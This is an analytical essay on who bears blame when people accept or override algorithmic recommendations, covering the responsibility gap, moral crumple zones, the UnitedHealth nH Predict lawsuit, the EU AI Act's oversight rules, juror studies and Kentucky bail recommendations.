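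A reviewer has control over a recommendation only if she can reject it and her rejection affects the outcome. A "reject" button gives her little control if a manager reverses her decisions or if she has only two seconds to press it. If she could be fired for pressing it too often, she can still reject a bad recommendation, but we would blame her less for approving it than we would blame someone whose job was safe.

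The knowledge condition requires a person to know enough to judge the risk of following the recommendation, such as what data the machine used, how often it errs on similar cases, and what it could not have taken into account. It can't require her to know whether the recommendation is right, because then she wouldn't need the machine. Ignorance excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have avoided it. A doctor who skips the scans to get home early doesn't know that one of them shows a bleed, but she is to blame for not knowing. A doctor whose hospital gives her ten seconds per scan has a much better excuse.

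Complacency falls somewhere in between. A doctor whose attention has faded after months of correct results from the software never decided to stop checking. She is more to blame if she knew this could happen and had a practical way to counter it, such as reading a random sample of scans before seeing the software's result.

Since she can't know the outcome in advance, we should judge her decision by the evidence she had. Suppose again that a missed bleed is bad enough to justify rejecting a clear result when the chance of error is 10%. If she has good grounds to put the chance at 20%, she is right to order a follow-up every time, even though the software will turn out to have been correct in four cases out of five. A colleague who accepts the same results without reading them will be right more often but deserves more blame. A hospital that investigates only the decisions that turned out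 badly will often criticise the wrong doctor.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. The operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, and by using the machine as described, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

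Machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses a meeting. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error will make some errors however well it is designed. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*, because nobody had enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it did.

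Matthias gives two reasons to doubt that this problem can be solved by having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He first argues that if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. That looks weaker today, when hospitals use software alongside specialists to save time or catch more disease. His better argument is that people can't effectively supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them to follow.

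The usual reply to Matthias is that the people who designed and deployed the machine meet both conditions. They can't predict each error, but they can estimate how many there will be. A hospital that runs 20,000 scans a year through software that fails on one in 200 can expect about 100 errors. It can decide whether to buy the software, which patients to use it on, and when to withdraw it. Matthias objects that a statistic can't guarantee how a particular lift will behave. But a person can be responsible for exposing others to a risk without knowing who will suffer. For example, a factory owner who pollutes a river is responsible for the illness that follows.

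This reply shows that someone is answerable for the risk, but there may still be nobody to blame for the harm. Suppose the hospital tested the software carefully, found that it missed fewer bleeds than doctors did, and monitored it in use. A patient may still die because of an error, even though the managers had control and knowledge and made a good decision. As with the vehicle on Mars, the fair response may be to share the cost through insurance or taxes. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, since the law can compensate a victim without finding anyone at fault.

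The reply also works less well when many people each did a small part of the work. The programmer may not know how the hospital uses the software, and the hospital may not know what data the programmer trained it on. Together they had enough control and knowledge to prevent the harm, but perhaps none of them did alone.

### The moral crumple zone

When many people contributed to a failure, whoever was closest to it may get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In this case the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for an outcome she had limited control over.

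One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that flew into ice crystals in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to France. The crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so control passed to the pilots. The aircraft also lost the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings stop providing enough lift. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, the opposite of what a stall requires. The other pushed his control stick forward, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Eventually the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

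The pilots made a serious mistake. Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover at first. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying them by hand, and the warnings discouraged the right action. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The official French report listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

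The rules for approving autopilots contributed to pilots being held responsible when handovers go wrong. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under these rules only the pilot can have failed.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in several patients. Plaintiffs and journalists blamed the manufacturer or the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Operators seem most at risk of unfair blame when a dramatic accident makes the news before anyone has worked out its causes.

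We need some idea of a person's share of the blame before we can say she is taking more than that, and the conditions of control and knowledge provide one. A doctor who signs off a scan is easy to blame because her name is in the record, while the names of the people who chose the software's threshold are not. As The Straits Times column points out, blaming whoever made the final decision may also do nothing to fix the system.

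### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, often without saying exactly what they mean. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on plays a part in the process but does not control it in any sense that matters. They propose two necessary conditions, which they also want to apply outside the military:

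- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: people can trace what the system did back to at least one person involved in its design or use, who was in a position to understand what it could do.

The haemorrhage software fails the tracking condition if doctors consider a missed bleed nine times as bad as a false alarm but the manufacturer tuned it to treat both errors alike. This is true even if a doctor signs every result. The software fails the tracing condition if it works badly on children's scans and nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer was in a position to know this.

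On this account, a machine can operate on its own and still be under human control. Software that cleared normal scans without a doctor might meet both conditions if its designers weighed the errors properly and someone at the hospital understood its limits. The account is more useful than a simple demand for human approval because software might meet neither condition even if a doctor approved each result.

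It is harder to say whose reasons the machine should respond to. An insurer's software might respond very reliably to the insurer's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the machine to respond to relevant *moral* reasons, so the insurer's wish presumably doesn't count. But people who disagree about which reasons are morally relevant will also disagree about whether a machine is under control. The tracing condition also doesn't specify how to divide responsibility when several people understood the system.

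### An experiment with a delivery drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) tested how people feel about their own responsibility when a machine narrows their choices. They showed 274 people ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one.

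In the first nine videos, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience a failure. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with only one selectable action decided more accurately and faster than the other groups, but felt less responsible. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or understood it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. People with one action did not hold the developer more responsible to compensate. The paper's abstract reports no change in how they judged the AI, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

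The gain in accuracy was built into the design, because the one remaining action was always correct until the last video. If the AI had sometimes removed the right action, people would have had only a wrong one to choose in those cases.

No action in the last video could have prevented the crash, so under the control condition the participants in all four groups were equally blameless. Those who had two or more actions available still felt more responsible, so their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they appeared to have a choice. A company could exploit this by offering its reviewers choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as human oversight.

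Participants who could select only one action could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. A reviewer who can only approve a recommendation or do nothing is in much the same position, but she may be under more pressure to think about it than the participants were, because they were not drone experts and their mistakes harmed nobody.

### A second for each claim

A lawsuit alleges that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Cigna is fighting the case.

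A doctor who spends one second on a claim can't know what is in it, so she isn't to blame for misjudging a detail on page 12 in the way a careless reader would be. But she knows she hasn't read it. If her signature leads the patient to believe that a doctor has considered the claim, she is responsible for that false impression. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have asked for more time or sent the claims back.

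Managers who set up a process in which a doctor signs 60 denials in a minute would bear more of the responsibility. If reading a claim takes three minutes, reading 60 takes three hours, so a manager who sees those signatures knows that nobody has read the claims. The manager also has the power to change the process.

An insurer might reply that a fixed rule could decide some claims well enough without medical judgement, such as those for treatments the policy plainly excludes. For those claims, the insurer should say that the decision was automatic and name someone responsible for the rule, instead of putting a doctor's signature on the decision.

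### An expert who is overruled

In 2021, employees of naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for US insurers, complained that their superiors were overruling them in favour of an algorithm. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, saw internal messages about the dispute. Staff had marked some seriously ill patients as not ready for discharge, including two who still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. The company's physician reviewers, who had the final say, cut off payment anyway.

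Suppose an employee was right that a patient needed to stay but had no control over the decision. She is not to blame for the denial, but she still has some responsibility for what she does next. She can record her objection and make sure the family knows how to appeal. If she sees the same error every week, she may have to report it outside her team or eventually refuse to take part. How much we can expect of her depends on what she would risk or give up by acting.

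The physician had control but may have lacked knowledge. A supervisor told staff that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Not knowing what is in the file is a poor excuse for someone whose job is to review it. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its reviewers to read all the documents.

If the staff's account is accurate, the employee knew what was wrong, but only the physician, who did not know, could have corrected it. A company can create this gap between knowledge and authority by the way it divides the work, even if its software never learns anything new. It could close the gap by requiring the physician to answer the employee's objection in writing before denying payment.

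### The nH Predict dispute

naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home or other facility. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Many of the patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the public insurance for older and disabled Americans.

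According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers had a 2022 target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. The 2023 target was less than 1%. It applied to a manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, together they could stay 101. Former employees said that managers who missed the target could be disciplined and possibly fired, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

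If one of those ten patients needed 16 extra days of intravenous medicine, the other nine would have to leave a total of 15 days early. A conscientious manager could also miss the target through bad luck alone. Suppose she has 27 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each. The predictions are right on average, but patients' actual needs have a standard deviation of 6 days. If everyone stays exactly as long as they need, she will exceed the target about 44% of the time.

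UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care and that medical directors made the coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target relied on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to the care of individual patients. Chance variation would largely cancel out across the company. But the former employees said supervisors held them to their individual figures, and one said she lost her job partly for missing the target.

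If their account is right, the case managers had limited control. They could recommend a longer stay only at some risk to themselves, and a physician could still refuse it. They also had little time to learn about each patient. One had 27 patients on her list, and as many as 40 in one recent week. The executives who set the target had much more control, and could foresee that it would discourage staff from departing from the algorithm. The target measured how closely stays matched the prediction, not whether the prediction was right.

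The algorithm may also have failed the tracking condition. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay depends partly on family support and on whether patients can afford to pay. An algorithm that learns from past stays may therefore predict a short one because similar patients ran out of money, which is no reason to think the next patient needs less care. UnitedHealth can trace each denial to the physician who signed it, but tracing also requires that the physician understand how the estimate was made and what it left out.

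Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that UnitedHealth denies any use of nH Predict. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the families also allege in their complaint that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure does not measure the algorithm's error rate.

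In that ruling, on 13 February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed two to continue, one that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and another that it failed to deal with patients in good faith. The insurance documents said clinical staff and physicians make the decisions about care, so the company could be liable for breaking that promise even if no individual employee was to blame. The court assumed the allegations were true to decide whether the case could go ahead, and has not ruled on whether they are.

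In October 2025, US Senator Blumenthal raised the concern that UnitedHealthcare's reviewers may have been under pressure to follow machine-generated recommendations (*Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, 2025). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI, including information on how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*).

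As of early December 2026, the case has not reached trial. May's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the families until 31 December to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. Under the order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

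## What the law requires of the human and how blame changes decisions

The families suing UnitedHealth rely partly on the insurer's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. European Union law will soon require many organisations to have a person who can overrule an AI system. Whether that person does so may depend on whether she expects more blame for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

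### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives oversight duties to the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For the haemorrhage software, these are the manufacturer and the hospital. The duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of the uses listed in Annex III, such as judging job applicants or creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, which Annex I covers.

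The provider's duties are in *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
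- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A stop button matters for a machine that acts by itself, like an automatic pump. A doctor reading scans mainly needs the power to disregard or override the software's result. The article requires that she be able to do this, but not that she do it well. A hospital whose doctors overrode the software at random could still meet this requirement.

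*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If an Annex III system helps make decisions about people, as in credit scoring, the deployer must also tell those people that it is using the system.

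The word "authority" could matter a great deal in practice. A case manager who could lose her job for departing from an algorithm's estimate, as former naviHealth employees described, would hardly have the authority to override it. "Support" might include enough time to read a case, but Article 26 sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Neither article holds the individual overseer liable for a wrong decision, since the duties fall on organisations.

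Regulators may struggle to check whether oversight works. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that they can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could catch an error. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests that a provider could make its claims about oversight credible by promising to pay if the oversight fails. A hospital could also use its logs to compare doctors' overrides with the final diagnoses, though six months of logs may be too short to catch errors that come to light late.

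The rule on automation bias is especially hard to enforce because a regulator can't observe awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law puts too much of this duty on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A manufacturer can display a warning, but the hospital decides how many scans a doctor reads per hour. Awareness alone may also do little to prevent the bias. The physicians in Pakistan who scored lower after receiving flawed advice had all completed 20 hours of training on AI.

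The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker caught 40% of wrong matches and their errors were independent, they would catch 64% between them. They would catch fewer if the same features of a face misled both.

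These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The later date would apply to the haemorrhage software, since CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* names medical devices among the Annex I products.

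Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital that buys the software in 2027 might therefore use it for years without the software being subject to these rules. A major update would bring it under the rules at about the time the doctors' experience with the old version became a poor guide to the new one.

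### When a score is already the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

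An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This human intervenes after the automated decision, while the overseer in the AI Act can intervene before any harm is done.

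A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA explained its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

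The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

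SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid one. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling depends on the factual finding about how banks used the scores. A score that a loan officer treats as one consideration among several might not count as a decision.

This makes the officer's behaviour legally important, but it is hard to judge from the decisions alone. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its officers may have followed the score without studying those 980 applications, or they may have studied every application and found that the score was usually right. The bank could also approve a few of these applicants at random, which would make its decisions look less automatic without making them better. A court would learn more from what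 the officers read, how long they took and whether they had reasons for their exceptions.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed weakening it, but a compromise draft among member states left that proposal out, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi.

### Who pays for the harm in Europe

The AI Act and the GDPR mostly set duties for organisations to meet before anyone is harmed, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. In 2022 the Commission proposed two liability directives, one for claims based on someone's fault and one for claims by people harmed by defective products.

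The Commission formally withdrew the first of these, the AI Liability Directive, in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that without the directive, national law generally governs claims based on fault.

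The withdrawal makes only a limited difference to overrides. In the proposal's recitals, which explain its purpose, the Commission said the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only given advice, because the victim can trace that harm to what the person did. A doctor who accepted the software's result would therefore probably have fallen outside the directive.

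The second proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the victim of a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Bauer notes that it also includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

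If the haemorrhage software and the doctor both miss a bleed, the patient's family could sue the manufacturer under the new rules. They would have to show, or get the court to presume, that the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect. One missed bleed would not be enough, since even good software misses some. The family could also sue the doctor or hospital under national law.

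Now suppose the software flagged the bleed and the doctor dismissed it. The family would have no obvious claim against the manufacturer, because the software worked. So the manufacturer may share the cost if a doctor follows a wrong result, but probably not if she rejects a correct one. This gives her and her hospital a reason to follow the software that is unrelated to its accuracy.

### Malpractice and insurance denials in America

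In American malpractice cases, courts review the doctor's decision after the harm has occurred. The patient usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused the injury. A doctor isn't automatically protected by following the software or liable for rejecting it. But the standard can change as practice changes. If most radiologists come to use such software, a radiologist who ignores it may find it harder to show that she acted reasonably.

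A doctor can feel safer following ordinary practice than following unusual advice from a model, even if the model is right. Suppose a model recommends twice the normal dose of a drug for a patient. If the doctor gives the normal dose and it fails, she can point to what her colleagues do. If she gives the double dose and it harms the patient, she has to defend both the treatment and her trust in the model.

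Some states also regulate a different case, in which an insurer uses software to decide what care to pay for. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, allows software to help an insurer review a request, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review such a denial personally, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

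These laws apply mainly to denials, so an insurer can still automate approvals. This makes sense if a wrong denial harms a patient more than a wrong approval harms the insurer. Arizona's wording seems aimed at the kind of batch signing that the lawsuit against Cigna alleges. However, a state can check for a signature much more easily than for whether the physician thought about the case. State laws may also do little for patients in Medicare Advantage plans, since federal law overrode most of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth.

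### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, juries decide many of the malpractice cases that reach trial, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who follow or reject a machine's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021).

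When the AI recommended standard care, people judged a doctor less harshly if she accepted the advice. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting it and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. These results suggest that jurors may be more tolerant of doctors who follow such advice than the scholars feared.

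Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested a case very like the haemorrhage example in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. People read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, with serious consequences for the patient, and decided whether the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The radiologist's mistake and the harm were the same in every version of the story, but the AI's role differed:

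| What the AI did | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Flagged the bleed, and the radiologist rejected the result | about 73% |
| No AI was used | about 56% |
| Also missed the bleed | about 50% |

People blamed the radiologist more for overruling an AI that was right. The AI's agreement did little to reduce blame, since the difference between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance. A second story about a missed lung cancer produced the same pattern.

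Some of the extra blame is reasonable, because an alarm is evidence of a bleed and a doctor who sees one should look again. How much rejecting the alarm should count against her depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If half its alarms are false, rejecting one after a careful look may be a good decision that turned out badly. Bernstein and colleagues also tested versions in which they told people how often the AI was wrong, and this tended to make people more lenient. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear about the software's error rates.

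Neither experiment reproduced a trial. The participants read short stories on their own, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury. But a doctor who has read about these results may change her behaviour even if real juries would treat her differently.

### How blame changes the decision to override

A person who cares only about avoiding blame faces these possibilities:

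| | She accepts it | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | No blame | Blame for rejecting good advice: *R* |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Blame for following bad advice: *F* | No blame |

The rule for weighing harms to patients works for blame too. If *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, she should override when

p > R / (F + R)

If the person overseeing a machine expects equal blame for rejecting good advice and following bad advice, she overrides it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If she expects four times as much blame for rejecting good advice, she defers until she is 80% sure that the machine is wrong. If she expects four times as much for following bad advice, she overrides once she thinks the chance of an error is above 20%.

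Any of these thresholds can be right. The doctor's incentives suit the patient if the ratio of *R* to *F* matches the ratio of the harms. When a missed bleed was nine times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the right thresholds were 10% for a clear result and 90% for an alarm.

The jurors' attitudes to AI would move these thresholds only slightly. Suppose the blame for a missed bleed is proportional to the share of people who sided with the patient. Blame is then 30% higher when the doctor has rejected a correct alarm and 11% lower when the software missed the bleed too. The doctor would reject an alarm once she was 92% sure it was false, instead of 90%, and reject a clear result once she saw an 11% chance that it was wrong, instead of 10%.

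The lack of blame for unnecessary follow-ups could have a much larger effect. Patients rarely sue over an extra scan that finds nothing. If the doctor expects only a tenth of the blame that the harm from an unnecessary follow-up would justify, she will reject a clear result once the chance that it is wrong reaches about 1%, and will reject an alarm only when she is 99% sure it is false. She would then accept nearly every alarm and order many pointless follow-ups on scans that the software had cleared. Someone who saw only how she treats alarms might conclude that she trusts the software too much, when she is protecting herself from being sued over a missed diagnosis.

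The doctor could also avoid the software altogether. If it flags a bleed that she wrongly dismisses, the alarm may be in the record, where a lawyer could find it. Without the software, the same mistake would probably look less serious to a jury. So a doctor who expects to disagree often with the software has a legal reason not to use it, even if it would help her patients.

Albright gives examples of this kind of pressure in other jobs. After a man released on low bail went on to kill, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the official assessment of the man's risk. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let a student go after software had rated the student as high risk. In both cases, critics could hold the machine's output against the person who departed from it, which is one way someone can become a moral crumple zone.

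### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Recommendations can also lower the decision-maker's risk of blame. Albright used a change in Kentucky's bail rules to separate this effect from the effect of the information an algorithm provides.

From March 2011, Kentucky used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A pending case added seven points, for example, and having no verified means of support added one. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer described the case by telephone to a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to get out of jail.

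In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the checklist worked. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The legislature decided how much of the risk predicted by the algorithm was acceptable when it set the cut-off for the recommendation at 14 points. About 90% of defendants were in the two groups with a recommendation. Before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match what judges already did, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points.

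Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare defendants just below the cut-off of 14 with those just above it, before and after the law. The two groups posed nearly the same risk, but only those below the cut-off received the new recommendation. The earlier cases matter because judges already treated people labelled "high risk" differently before the law.

Lenient decisions rose by about 40% among defendants just below the cut-off. Part of this rise might have come from the risk level itself, because the law also required judges to consider it, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone had raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for these defendants. If judges had previously released 20 of 100 such defendants without money bail, the recommendation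 would raise that number to between 26 and 28.

She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges needed little help from an algorithm to see that these defendants were low risk, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright explains the change with a model in which judges care about blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can. In the model, a judge requires money bail when

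m · B > d · D

Here *m* is the probability that the defendant will commit misconduct if released without money bail, and *B* is the blame the judge would then face. *d* is the probability that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is how bad it is for the judge to have jailed someone.

If *d* is 50%, *D* is 2 and *B* is 10, the judge requires money bail when the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature and *B* falls to 7, that threshold rises to about 14%. She then releases more people, although her opinion of each defendant is the same. Albright told McKay in *Who decides?* (2025) that the legislature may now get some of the blame for a lenient choice.

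The study shows convincingly that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, but the evidence that blame was the reason is indirect. Judges may also have felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for mistakes. A better test would vary judges' exposure to criticism while keeping the recommendation the same.

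The Kentucky results also don't show whether the judges' decisions became more accurate. The law pushed judges towards releasing more people, as the legislature wanted. A recommendation in the other direction could presumably push them towards jailing more. Albright cites a study of US immigration enforcement in which release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

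### Judges facing re-election

Elections change how much criticism a judge can expect without changing what she knows about a defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote.

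The judges went back to their old habits after the election, which suggests that they had been responding to public scrutiny rather than learning that the algorithm was better than they had thought. But they may have feared blame for releasing a dangerous person more than blame for rejecting the algorithm. Voters can punish a judge for a released defendant's crime whether or not the algorithm advised against the release, so this pattern alone can't show which kind of blame the judges feared more.

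Under the scrutiny of a close election, judges agreed with the machine more often, and some defendants probably went to jail because of when their cases came up. Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct before trial, and concluded that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

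## Whether people should keep the duty to reject machine recommendations

Bail judges under public scrutiny agreed with an algorithm more often, but their decisions hardly improved. If blame doesn't make people better at rejecting a machine's mistakes, perhaps they should not have that duty. In 2026 people began to dispute this openly, mostly in medicine. Some want people to keep the duty, some want to drop it wherever machines do better, and some want to give it to the organisation that uses the machine.

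### The argument for keeping the duty

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework in August 2026 that keeps physicians at the centre of care. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* lists the responsibilities that the AMA thinks will outlast changes in technology: human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of the technology. Pope Leo XIV made a broader claim on 30 October, when he told AI experts that decisions affecting "human life, freedom and the use of force" must always stay under effective, informed and responsible human oversight, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*.

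Put together, their case runs:

1. Someone must answer for a decision that affects a person's life or freedom, and a machine can't.
2. People see things about a case that machines miss.
3. Those affected by a decision are owed a person who can reconsider it.
4. People should therefore keep the duty to reject a machine's recommendations.

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo writes that a machine can't answer for a decision because it has no moral conscience and bears no responsibility for the consequences. He adds that if an algorithm decides who deserves a loan or a job and nobody is responsible for its judgement, rejections look neutral and become hard to challenge.

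But a hospital director can answer for software without reviewing each of its results. The encyclical calls for clear responsibility at every stage, from the designers to the people who rely on a system for concrete decisions. A defender of the duty can reply that the director could explain why the hospital bought the software, but not why the hospital sent a particular patient home. The encyclical also calls for someone to be able to justify a decision, challenge it and remedy the harm. To do that, a person has to look at the case, though perhaps only after someone complains.

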